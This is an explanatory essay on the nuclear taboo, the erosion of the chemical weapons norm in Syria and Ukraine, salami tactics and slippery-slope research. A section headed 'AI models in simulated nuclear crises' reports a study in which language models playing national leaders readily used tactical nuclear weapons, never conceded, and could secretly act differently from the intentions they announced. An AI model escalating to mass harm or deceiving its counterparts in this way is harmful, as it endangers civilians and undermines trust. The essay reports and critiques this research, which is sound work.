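Other explanations of nuclear non-use don't require a taboo. The simplest is deterrence, meaning that nobody used the bomb because they feared being bombed in return. Deterrence explains a good deal about relations between the superpowers, but it explains less well why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, or the Soviet Union in its long war in Afghanistan, since their opponents had none. It also doesn't fit the timing well, because the nuclear stalemate between the superpowers arrived only in the 1960s, after the first signs of a taboo. A defender of deterrence could answer that the nuclear-armed Soviet Union backed North Korea and North Vietnam, but that answer works for Afghanistan only if Soviet leaders expected the United States to retaliate on behalf of the rebels.

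The political scientist Scott Sagan instead calls non-use a "tradition" based on prudence. Leaders hold back because a nuclear strike would set a precedent that others might follow, harming the leaders' own country. Tannenwald replies that leaders themselves talked about a taboo and felt a moral obligation. Leaders would usually hold back under either account, so the way they reach the decision is more useful evidence. Records of officials weighing the consequences of a nuclear option and rejecting it would favour prudence, while records in which nobody raises the option even where it would clearly help would favour a taboo. In the American records, officials often weighed such consequences in the 1950s and did so less by the 1960s, although Rusk and McNamara had military and political objections as well as moral ones.

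The two accounts also differ on what would follow a violation. Sagan argues that a violation easily disrupts a tradition but not a taboo, though no violation has occurred to test this.

The world may also have been lucky. Some critics of deterrence believe that luck was the main reason the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange. Records of near-misses could help show whether someone's scruples stopped a crisis or whether it ended by chance. But luck doesn't rule out the other explanations. The taboo may be real and still too weak to hold in a crisis worse than any so far.

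### What people say when a nuclear strike would pay

Historians can't test whether the United States would have used the bomb in the Korean War if it had had a better target, but survey researchers can vary such conditions in hypothetical scenarios. If a taboo is real, changing the costs and benefits should not easily change people's beliefs about it, according to Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011), which reported on an early draft of the best-known study.

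*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) compared Americans' willingness to use nuclear and conventional weapons against critical targets. Americans were far more willing to use nuclear weapons when the nuclear weapon was more likely to destroy the target. Most of those who objected seemed to fear setting a precedent that other states could use against the United States or its allies. This fear fits Sagan's account of prudence, and the study found little sign of a taboo.

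In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) then posed a modern version of the choice Truman is often said to have faced. In a hypothetical war with Iran, the United States could launch a ground invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers or use a nuclear weapon on Iranian civilians. The strike would kill 100,000 civilians in one version and 2 million in another. Stanford News (2017) quotes Sagan's summary that 60% of Americans would approve of killing the 2 million. Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to approve.

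The result depended partly on the options respondents had. In another version, they could also choose a peace deal that let Iran's supreme leader stay on as a spiritual figure with no political power and gave him immunity from prosecution for war crimes. According to War on the Rocks, 41.1% chose this deal.

Schwartz (2024) asked whether people would condemn a nuclear strike by another country. American planners had long expected that they would. A 1950 policy paper predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, but that proportionately more people abroad would doubt it was just. In experiments in the United States and India, Schwartz randomly varied which country used the weapon. He reports in Lawfare that support was no lower when an ally or partner launched the strike than when the respondent's own government did, and that between 37% and 54%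 supported foreign strikes. This is a problem for a norm that depends on outside disapproval. However, none of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons, so respondents had little reason to worry about retaliation.

The most recent experiments had similar results. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. Even people opposed to nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the number of expected US troop deaths rose. Psychic numbing, in which people feel less for each victim as the number of victims rises, also increased support. Support grew most among people with strongly punitive attitudes.

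Another research team used a similar last-resort scenario and got a different result. Majorities of both civilian and military respondents opposed the strike, according to the researchers' own account, which the state newspaper Iran Daily reprinted. Many thought the question itself was immoral, and 21% of Americans with military training said nobody should ever use nuclear weapons. Someone who holds a taboo would be expected to refuse to consider the question, but a survey that offers only a choice between two attacks cannot record that refusal. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object more broadly that fictitious scenarios leave out the real political stakes and context.

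These numbers don't predict what a president would do, because a respondent can approve of a strike without facing allies, generals or the consequences. Long-running polls found majorities against first use in general, so some people evidently support the rule until they hear about a case where breaking it would save American soldiers. But support for Truman's decision to use the bomb fell from 85% just after the war to 45% in 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*.

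Dulles and Eisenhower were restrained partly by their expectation of public revulsion. A president who had read the surveys would expect less of it at home, at least in a war that was killing many Americans. But Dulles also worried about opinion in allied countries, and surveys in the United States and India provide little evidence of how Germans or Japanese would react.

### Erosion without use

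A taboo on use could weaken for decades without being violated. In 2005, Tannenwald listed signs of weakening to look for, including new nuclear states, doctrines that gave nuclear weapons more roles, routine reliance on nuclear threats, and "mini-nukes" that blurred the line with conventional weapons. She thought even loose talk about the usefulness of nuclear weapons could do harm.

Several of these signs have appeared. In 1993 Russia dropped the Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and in 2000 it said it might use them in response to a conventional attack. It widened the stated conditions for using them again in November 2024. India promised in 1999 never to strike first, then in 2003 made an exception for chemical and biological attacks.

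In *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age*, Tannenwald and Acton describe a conflict between making nuclear weapons less deadly to civilians and keeping them from being used. The American B61-12 bomb has an adjustable yield and is more accurate than its predecessors. James Miller, a Pentagon official who helped plan it, called reducing civilian deaths "both a more credible and a more ethical approach". Dulles made essentially the same argument in 1957. But a bomb that kills fewer bystanders is also easier to justify using first. Small warheads have existed since 1957 without anyone firing one in war, so their existence alone does not show that the taboo is failing. The greater danger is probably that planners come to treat them as a normal option.

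Treaties have lapsed as well. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to leave themselves open to each other's missiles, which made sense only if neither meant to strike first. The United States withdrew in 2002. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019 after each side accused the other of cheating, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range arsenals, expired in February 2026. These agreements recorded a shared view that the weapons existed to deter and obliged officials on both sides to keep talking about it, although none of them banned nuclear use.

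By late 2026 no state had violated the taboo, but the treaties and doctrines that implement it were clearly weaker than they had been thirty years earlier, a decline that counting violations alone would not show.

### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Russia accompanied its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 with nuclear threats intended to keep Western forces out. The Economist's *Russia's invasion of Ukraine has eroded the nuclear taboo* gives one view of the effect. The argument for this view is that Russia used its arsenal to shield a war of conquest, which goes well beyond deterring an attack on itself. If this works, other nuclear states may try it, and such threats will become ordinary.

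World Politics Review's *The War in Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo* reports a discussion among scholars who were less sure. Lauren Sukin of the London School of Economics pointed out that the taboo forbids using nuclear weapons, so a threat to use them cannot violate it. Rebecca Gibbons of the Center for Strategic and International Studies added that nuclear deterrence has always relied on threats. The panel agreed that threats are a poor measure of the taboo's strength.

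The reactions to the threats are better evidence, and some were strong. In November 2022 the G20, of which Russia is a member, declared both the use and the threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". That goes further than the taboo, which covers only use. Russia has also fought a long and costly war, with some humiliating retreats, without using a nuclear weapon. This raises the old dispute over whether the taboo, fear of the Western response or a lack of good targets explains the restraint. Russia seems to have made nuclear threats more normal, but there is little evidence that it has made nuclear use more acceptable.

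### Whether to answer a nuclear attack in kind

If someone did use a nuclear weapon, Tannenwald expects the response to matter more than the violation. If a rogue state used one against American troops, for example, other governments could strengthen the taboo by treating the attack as an outrage and punishing it severely. She argues that the United States would have to respond without nuclear weapons to preserve the view that they are unacceptable. A nuclear reply might restore deterrence, but it would also confirm that a responsible government could use the bomb in some circumstances.

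She does not think restraint would guarantee success. A taboo like the one on incest can survive many violations because most happen in private and a large society remains to condemn them. A nuclear explosion is public, and the society of states is small and has few ways of containing the damage. Even a limited strike could therefore make nuclear use legitimate in some kinds of conflict.

Her advice is easiest for the United States to follow because it has powerful conventional forces. A weaker country under nuclear attack might have no effective reply except a nuclear one, and an ally that had relied on an American nuclear guarantee might see restraint as abandonment. In these cases the taboo conflicts with deterrence, although the two tend to support each other in peacetime.

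### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

AI language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about both the horror of nuclear war and Cold War strategy. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how three of them would behave as leaders of fictional nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves, over 329 turns in total.

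Every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to imitate accidents.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The rates for each model were:

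| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of a simulated accident after it had chosen a slightly less extreme option. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

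The models mostly discussed nuclear use as a practical matter. They recognized the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as a distinct threshold but crossed it readily, and they showed real reluctance only at all-out war, which is roughly where Dulles wanted the line. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception because it tried to limit its strikes to military targets. It was less restrained under a deadline, using tactical weapons in every game with one and in 17% of games without.

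Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1962. He also raises the possibility that people would do the same under enough pressure, but have not yet faced that much.

The game's design may explain much of the result. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and nuclear weapons had an extra advantage over conventional forces. A large enough lead won the game outright. The simulation therefore rewarded the escalation it was measuring. The instructions also described one leader as a risk-taker, and some told the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again. Twenty-one games are too few for precise rates, and all three companies have since released newer models.

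No humans played the same game, so Payne's study cannot show that the models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. The Americans in the survey experiments also became more willing when told that a nuclear strike would work better. An earlier study that Payne cites compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. A stronger test of the taboo would put both groups through a game in which using a nuclear weapon brings no advantage, then slowly raise the advantage to see which group uses one first.

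## How the chemical weapons norm formed and what violations did to it

The prohibition on chemical weapons has survived several violations, while nobody knows whether the nuclear taboo would survive one. Italy, Iraq and Syria all used chemical weapons on a large scale, and other governments responded with anything from mild protest to missile strikes.

### How gas came to be set apart

In 1899, at a peace conference in The Hague, governments agreed not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gas, which no one had yet developed. Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter. The ban applied only to wars between countries that had signed it, and it lapsed if a country that had not signed joined the fighting.

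In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders in the trenches. The Hague text covered shells, not cylinders, but Germany also made a more radical argument, that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. If that was true, there was no reason for a special rule about gas. Both sides then used gas until the end of the war.

Richard Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the ban's revival was partly luck. In Britain and the United States after the war, chemical companies wanted protective tariffs and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid closure. Both spread exaggerated, frightening stories about future gases, although gas was easier to defend against than other new weapons. Opponents of gas told the same stories, and the lobbying unintentionally strengthened the case for a ban.

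At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon and banning it only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a ban on any first use instead. The other delegates agreed because they thought the clause merely repeated older bans and would not stop them preparing for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of gas in war and let states keep their stocks.

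In the US Senate, David Reed objected that the Protocol would force Americans to shoot or bayonet their enemies "instead of blinding them for an hour or so". Dulles later defended small nuclear weapons in much the same way. Price uses the claim that gas is humane to track the norm's strength. Germany made this claim in 1915 and Reed in the 1920s, but neither Italy in the 1930s nor Iraq in the 1980s did.

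In the Second World War, the main powers did not use gas on European battlefields. Historians usually give three reasons: fear of retaliation, a general abhorrence of gas backed by the Protocol, and armies that had not prepared to use it. Price argues that the second, the norm against gas, underlies the other two. Armies were unprepared partly because law and public opinion had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon, and fear of retaliation doesn't explain why governments dreaded gas more than the firebombing they used freely. His best evidence comes from the Pacific, where American forces did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, even though it would have been very effective and Price sees no threat of retaliation in kind.

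Japan used gas in China and Germany murdered people in gas chambers, so the norm survived only as a rule about how the great powers fought one another.

### A ban on possession, with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, also bans making and keeping chemical weapons. Members must declare their stocks and factories and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The OPCW, based in The Hague, also checks civilian chemical plants. By 2017 only four states remained outside the treaty.

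The Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Chlorine is legal for purifying water but becomes a chemical weapon if someone drops it on a village. A violator therefore can't avoid the ban by choosing a substance that isn't on any list. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died in prison from epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias addressed the case in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), saying that the Convention covers any toxic chemical used to harm people, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

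Inspectors have much less power over a government that lies or refuses to cooperate. When reports of chemical attacks emerged from Sudan's civil war, Arias told member states that his staff had no authority to investigate on their own initiative.

### Ethiopia and the Iran-Iraq war

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935 and attacked soldiers and civilians with mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs. Both countries had accepted the Geneva Protocol. The League of Nations imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion itself, but left out oil and lifted the sanctions in July 1936, after Italy had won. Italy seems to have faced almost no additional penalty for the gas attacks.

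Italian officials argued that Ethiopia was "not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation". Some observers feared that gas would be routine in the next European war. It was not, in Price's view partly because Europeans regarded colonial wars as a separate category. The unpunished violation therefore did little to weaken the norm among the powers that had written it, but it confirmed that people elsewhere could not rely on it.

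Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops in the 1980s, and against its own Kurdish citizens, killing thousands in the town of Halabja in March 1988. UN investigators confirmed the use of gas during the war, and the Security Council condemned it but imposed no sanctions for it. Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of the war. Even then, it said it supported the general rule and claimed an exception for defending its territory. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, reversed the Italian argument in July 1988 when he told critics that "you are living on a civilized continent".

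The Security Council ordered Iraq to destroy its chemical weapons under inspection only in 1991, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and a coalition had defeated it. Governments finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention the following year. Other states upheld the norm despite Iraq's use of gas and soon strengthened it, but too late to help the victims of the 1980s.

### How Syria's government got away with chlorine

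American leaders drew an explicit red line around chemical weapons in Syria. When critics asked President Barack Obama about it in 2013, he replied that the world, not he, had set it. Price (2013) largely agrees in *The World's Red Line*, but adds that Obama's own choices mattered.

In the spring of 2013, the United States and France said that President Bashar al-Assad's forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, in limited attacks on rebels, but there was little response. On 21 August, days after UN investigators arrived in the country, a much larger sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Price (Good Authority, 2017) suggests that Assad might have taken the earlier inaction as permission.

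Obama threatened air strikes, then asked Congress to approve them. Secretary of State John Kerry indicated that Assad could avoid an attack by giving up his chemical weapons within a week, and Russia took up the idea. Syria joined the Convention in September 2013. Inspectors eventually verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, and other countries destroyed the chemicals it handed over. The thesis *The Chemical Weapons Convention and Norm Enforcement* (2014) credits this success to a powerful state that could credibly threaten force and chose to hold back, and to a treaty that already had procedures for disarmament.

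Reports of chlorine bombs began in 2014. Chlorine was convenient for a Syrian government that had just disarmed, because it has so many civilian uses that no one could remove it from the country. In 2016 a joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for at least three attacks and the Islamic State for one with mustard gas. Russia rejected the findings and, often joined by China, used its Security Council veto to protect Syria from penalties. In April 2017 the government used sarin again. President Donald Trump ordered a missile strike, and his secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, warned that because Assad's continued attacks had met no response, he was "normalizing the use of chemical weapons".

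So weak responses to smaller attacks twice came before a larger one. Price has no doubt that impunity encouraged Assad to keep using chlorine. He claims more tentatively that it also led Assad to return to sarin, which Assad may have done for other reasons.

By early 2017 the working limit seemed to have moved from any chemical weapon to nerve agents, but the number of deaths seems to have mattered at least as much as the chemical. In April 2018 two chlorine cylinders killed 43 people in Douma, according to Arab News' *Watchdog blames Syria's air force for deadly chlorine attack*, and within days the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets. An attack that injured people without killing many could pass almost unnoticed. In October 2016 a Syrian helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder near a hospital in Kafr Zeita, injuring 35 named people. The OPCW (2026) assigned responsibility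 for it more than nine years later.

### Naming the violator and suspending its vote

Russia's veto ended the joint team in November 2017. Seven months later the members of the Convention, where no country has a veto, gave the OPCW its own investigators with authority to name those responsible for attacks in Syria. In April 2020 these investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. The member states then gave Syria 90 days to declare what it had hidden. Syria did not, and in April 2021 they took away its right to vote, stand for the Executive Council and hold office. No member had received this penalty before, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

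Syria's loss of its vote in The Hague was a light penalty for gassing towns. The air strikes probably mattered more, and none of the attacks the team has attributed so far came after Douma. But inspectors are still examining an alleged attack from May 2019, and by then Assad was winning the war and had less need of gas.

After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government opened sites and archives to OPCW inspectors, whose findings make the 2013 disarmament look much less complete. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists more than 100 others that may have been part of the program. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. But cooperation has been imperfect. When inspectors arrived at a base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders,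 the cylinders were gone, and Syrian officials said someone had destroyed them at a scrapyard.

On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal sponsored by 67 states. The 2021 decision had required Syria to meet every demand first, but 19 of the inspectors' 26 outstanding questions were still open. Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that members had created an exceptional route the previous November by letting the Council consider partial progress.

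This resembles erosion, because members relaxed a condition when a state could not meet it. But the government that committed the attacks had fallen, its successor was helping inspectors, and Syria still had to declare and destroy its weapons. According to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026), Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs by September, the first such destruction since 2014. A future violator could still cite the decision as a precedent, though it would struggle to show that its circumstances were similar.

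### Whether Syria damaged the norm

Scholars disagreed about the damage to the norm. Soon after the Ghouta attack, Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or not taboo* that it was reinforcing the norm, because both sides denied responsibility and the outcry was so widespread. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* questions that optimism, noting that the threatened strikes never came, the Security Council failed to agree on how to assign blame for Ghouta, and most of those responsible seemed unlikely to face trial soon.

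*Syria and the chemical weapons taboo* argues that the taboo failed in Syria and that applying it made the crisis worse. This argument deserves serious consideration partly because the chemical attack on Ghouta moved outside governments to act in a way that more than 100,000 casualties from other weapons had not. A government that is punished only for using gas may infer that it can keep using bombs and bullets.

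In 2017 Price conceded that the lack of response to the chlorine attacks was "a serious failure to reinforce the taboo", since norms depend on punishing violators. But he still did not expect chemical weapons to become routine, because no party in Syria had defended using them and even the Islamic State denied using them. He contrasted this with the norm against torture, which had faced more vigorous challenges. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) later asked experts whether chemical weapons use had become normal. Alex Simon, a Syria analyst, answered that it had not, because the taboo had enough symbolic weight to prompt the latest Western strikes.

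Price is right that denying a violation damages a rule less than redefining its terms. Bybee's memo changed what "torture" appeared to mean, and other officials could reuse his definition, whereas Assad's denials left the meaning of "chemical weapon" unchanged. But denial is easy, particularly for a government with an ally on the Security Council to repeat it, and is little evidence of compliance. It moves the argument from whether gas is acceptable to who used it, so Russia's veto of the investigators did more harm than its speeches, and the new team was worth having even though it could not punish anyone.

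*The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* argues that some citizens privately support using such weapons but keep quiet because they fear social disapproval. If so, part of the norm's apparent support depends on people expecting that disapproval, and repeated attacks without consequences could quickly weaken that support.

The violations in Syria seem to have damaged compliance with the norm and its enforcement, but left endorsement of it almost intact. It is less clear whether the damage spread. In October 2025 Arias said that allegations of chemical weapons use had been growing around the world for several years, but allegations are easy to make in wartime, so use may not have grown as much.

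### The exception for tear gas

The Convention deliberately allows police to use riot-control agents, which are chemicals such as CS, the common tear gas, that irritate or disable people for a short time. Article I forbids using the same chemicals "as a method of warfare".

The ban on tear gas in war looks odd because it protects people whom soldiers may legally shoot. One reason for it is that soldiers under a cloud of gas cannot tell whether it is tear gas or something lethal, and may retaliate with something worse. Another is that armies generally use tear gas to drive soldiers out of cover, where other weapons can kill them, and rarely as an alternative to killing.

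Even experts can overlook the wartime use of tear gas. Price and Tannenwald list Vietnam among the wars in which armies refrained from using chemical weapons, although American forces used large amounts of CS, a tear gas, there. The United States maintained at the time that the Geneva Protocol did not cover tear gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention settled the question for its members by explicitly banning its use in war.

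The exception can still widen in small steps. Because tear gas is legal for policing, a state can manufacture it and issue it to its security forces. Some of those forces guard borders or occupied territory, where policing and fighting are hard to separate. A commander who has tear gas grenades may use them against an enemy position and argue that they are less harmful than explosives. If nobody objects, the next commander may try a stronger chemical. Disputes over the boundary are already common. *Oman in joint statement on chemical weapons* (2025), from Oman's Foreign Ministry, reports that 23 countries condemned the use of riot-control agents in Israeli military operations against civilians in November 2025.

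Russia had already used chemicals stronger than tear gas under the policing exception. In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol of drugs related to the painkiller fentanyl, which act on the central nervous system, then stormed the building. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the drugs. The Convention allows toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control" and does not explicitly limit the police to tear gas. A government could therefore claim to be developing these drugs for its police while gaining a weapon its army could use.

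In December 2021 the members of the Convention voted, over Russia's opposition, to close this gap by declaring that spraying such drugs as an aerosol is not consistent with law enforcement. The decision doesn't affect hospitals or ordinary tear gas. It singles out a practice that is easy to recognize and hard to make safe, since nobody can control the dose that each person in a crowded room inhales. Because the members adopted an interpretation and did not amend the treaty, a government that voted against it may still claim that it is not bound, but it can no longer claim that the question is open.

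### Tear gas in Ukraine

The wartime ban on tear gas is now under heavy strain. OPCW experts have visited Ukraine three times at its request and confirmed the tear gas CS in battlefield samples. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026), Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases in which Russia used chemical munitions. This is one belligerent's count, but even a small fraction of it would mean that Russian units use tear gas routinely. In May 2024, the United States also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War.

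Russia has made its own accusations, telling the Executive Council in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces had fired munitions containing chloropicrin that January and April, according to Aleshin (2026) on the Russian state news site Vesti.

The OPCW cannot settle the matter by itself, because its authority to identify perpetrators covers only Syria. Arias told members in March 2026 that any similar system for another country would be their decision. Ukraine instead became the first state to use a 2018 provision that lets the organization lend technical expertise to a national investigation. On 17 November 2026, the OPCW published the resulting report, which attributes a CS attack near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024 to Russian troops. Ukrainian authorities also named a suspect, Colonel Petro Popov. They say he planned the attacks in that area, where at least seven CS grenades fell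 on border guards' positions over about four months, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua (2026).

The OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, which does not amount to endorsing Ukraine's conclusion. Russia's envoy replied that the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*. Like Assad, Russia disputes the facts rather than defending the practice. More than thirty countries and the European Union then demanded an immediate end to the use of toxic chemicals and riot-control agents as a method of warfare in Ukraine, according to Fenbert (2026), in *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*.

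Russia has faced modest consequences so far. In 2024 the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Russian military units and institutes they linked to chemical weapons, but Russia was already under extensive sanctions for the invasion. Tear gas also attracts less attention than sarin because it seldom kills by itself, and because governments have worse acts to condemn in the war, such as daily missile attacks. In March 2026 Britain's representative, Chris Rampling, called Russia's use of prohibited chemicals "habitual" in his *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Even with far stronger evidence of mass harm in Syria, the member states took a year to suspend it after investigators first named its air force as responsible for chemical attacks.

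## Why small steps meet little resistance

A government that wants to stop Russian troops from using tear gas has to spend money or use up diplomatic goodwill, and preventing any single grenade hardly justifies either. Cold War strategists worked out how much an opponent can gain through such small steps, even against a defender who sees exactly what is happening. Psychologists and sociologists have since asked whether people also stop noticing that a limit has moved, and their evidence is more mixed.

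### Salami tactics

Salami tactics means taking something in slices, each too thin to be worth a fight. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the name to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed in the late 1940s to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon one part of their party after another. The strategist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to the superpowers. Either could begin intruding on the other's sphere of influence with moves "too small to provoke a reaction" and then gradually enlarge them.

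In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling imagines a parent who tells a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in. When nobody objects, he stands up, since no more of him is in the water than before, and then he starts to wade. "Pretty soon we are calling to him not to swim out of sight," Schelling writes.

Suppose a challenger wants to take ten steps. Each step would do a defending government 1 unit of harm, and resisting a step would do it 5. If resisting stops only the step in question, the defender would suffer 5 units of harm to avoid 1. It therefore lets every step pass and suffers 10 units in total, although it made no obvious mistake at any single step.

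The defender does better if one act of resistance would end the whole advance, but then it has to act early:

| When the defender resists | Already lost | Cost of resisting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Step 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Step 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Step 6 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Step 8 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Never | 10 | 0 | 10 |

From the seventh step on, the defender loses less by giving in than by resisting, even if resisting would end the dispute permanently. A defender that waits for a clearer provocation may have too little left to protect by the time one comes.

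A single act of resistance does not necessarily end the advance. A challenger that fails at step four can try again next month, knowing that the defender would again lose 1 by yielding and 5 by resisting. Neither side has a reason to treat step four differently from step three. Resistance has a lasting effect only if both sides expect the defender to hold at the same particular place.

Schelling's answer was the focal point, a solution that people settle on because each expects the others to think of it too. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Another station and time would have worked just as well if both people had chosen them, but neither would have expected the other to. A river or a mountain range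 can be a focal point for a border, and zero can be one for a limit on a weapon.

If there is a conspicuous line in front of the first step, both sides understand that a defender who gives way there will probably give way everywhere. The defender is therefore deciding about a loss of 10 and can reasonably give up 5 to prevent it. If the challenger expects this, it may not try, and then the defender loses nothing. The line has to come early enough to be worth defending. A line before step four still protects seven steps, but a line before step eight protects only three, which is too few to justify giving up 5.

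Resistance is even less likely when many governments share the loss, as they do with most international norms. Suppose twenty governments share it equally. Each stands to lose only 0.5 from all ten steps together, so none would give up 5 to resist alone, however clear the line is. If they split that burden equally, each gives up 0.25 and resisting is worthwhile again. A conspicuous line therefore helps a group much more if its members have also agreed on who will act.

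A challenger can blur even a clear line by giving each step an innocent explanation. *Credible Commitments*, a set of university lecture notes on deterrence, describes how this might have happened in Cold War Berlin. Clashes break out on the border, and the East blames imperialist provocation. A Soviet division arrives to keep things calm. East Germany then closes the corridor to West Berlin, as an exercise of its sovereignty, and offers to supply the city itself. After each move, Western governments have to decide whether it counts as an invasion. These are applicatory disputes, meaning disputes about whether a particular act crosses the line, and the defender can lose the city before resolving them.

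Schelling's other remedy was to take the decision away from the defender. The Western garrison in Berlin was too small to hold the city, but an attack would have killed its soldiers and made a wider war hard to avoid. He also observed that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had stayed up all night recalculating. A defender that recalculates at every step loses 10 in the example. The main practical advantage of a taboo may be that people who hold one do not weigh each case.

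Maass finds that salami tactics appeal most when, among other things, retaliation would hurt those who retaliate, the victim is unlikely to reverse the gain, and the challenger can calm fears about what it will take next. An AI developer can easily be in that position without intending to use such tactics. Stopping a popular product is expensive, customers soon depend on it, and the company can sincerely promise that the next model will get a fresh review. Unlike Rákosi, people who wear down a safety limit often don't know where they are heading.

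### Experiments on gradual change

The best-known experiment on whether people overlook slow wrongdoing has failed to replicate. Gino and Bazerman (2009) reported in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* that observers tolerate cheating more readily when it grows gradually. In February 2025 Max Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators account for the data in their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication that did not confirm the results. He had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them. He also reported there that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had access to the raw data. FORRT's catalogue of replication attempts, *Failed replications*, lists only one attempt for this paper, and it failed.

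Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 after an investigation into fraud allegations that centred on other papers, according to GBH News's *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). She denies wrongdoing. She is suing the university and says it punished her more harshly than male professors accused of similar misconduct, according to Poets & Quants' *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (2025).

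Few other experiments have tested the question as directly as this one. Seventy-six participants looked at photographs of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected somebody else's estimate of the total. The jar always held about $10. One group saw ten accurate estimates and then a jump to $14, while for the other group the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Participants earned more by approving high estimates but risked a $5 penalty if a random check caught them approving a bad one. Once both groups were judging the same $14 estimates, the gradual group reportedly approved 52% of them and the abrupt group 24%. In a second study, with 74 people, the figures were 43% and 12%. These numbers deserve little weight because of the failed replication.

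*The slippery slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) reports four experiments on people who cheat, rather than on those who watch them. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students solved maths problems over three rounds, marked their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope of cash. A hidden code let the researchers check their honesty later. Some students could take $2.50 for each correct answer in every round. Others got nothing until the third round, when they too could take $2.50. For the rest, the payment rose from 25 cents to $1 and then to $2.50, and these students cheated at about twice the rate of the others.

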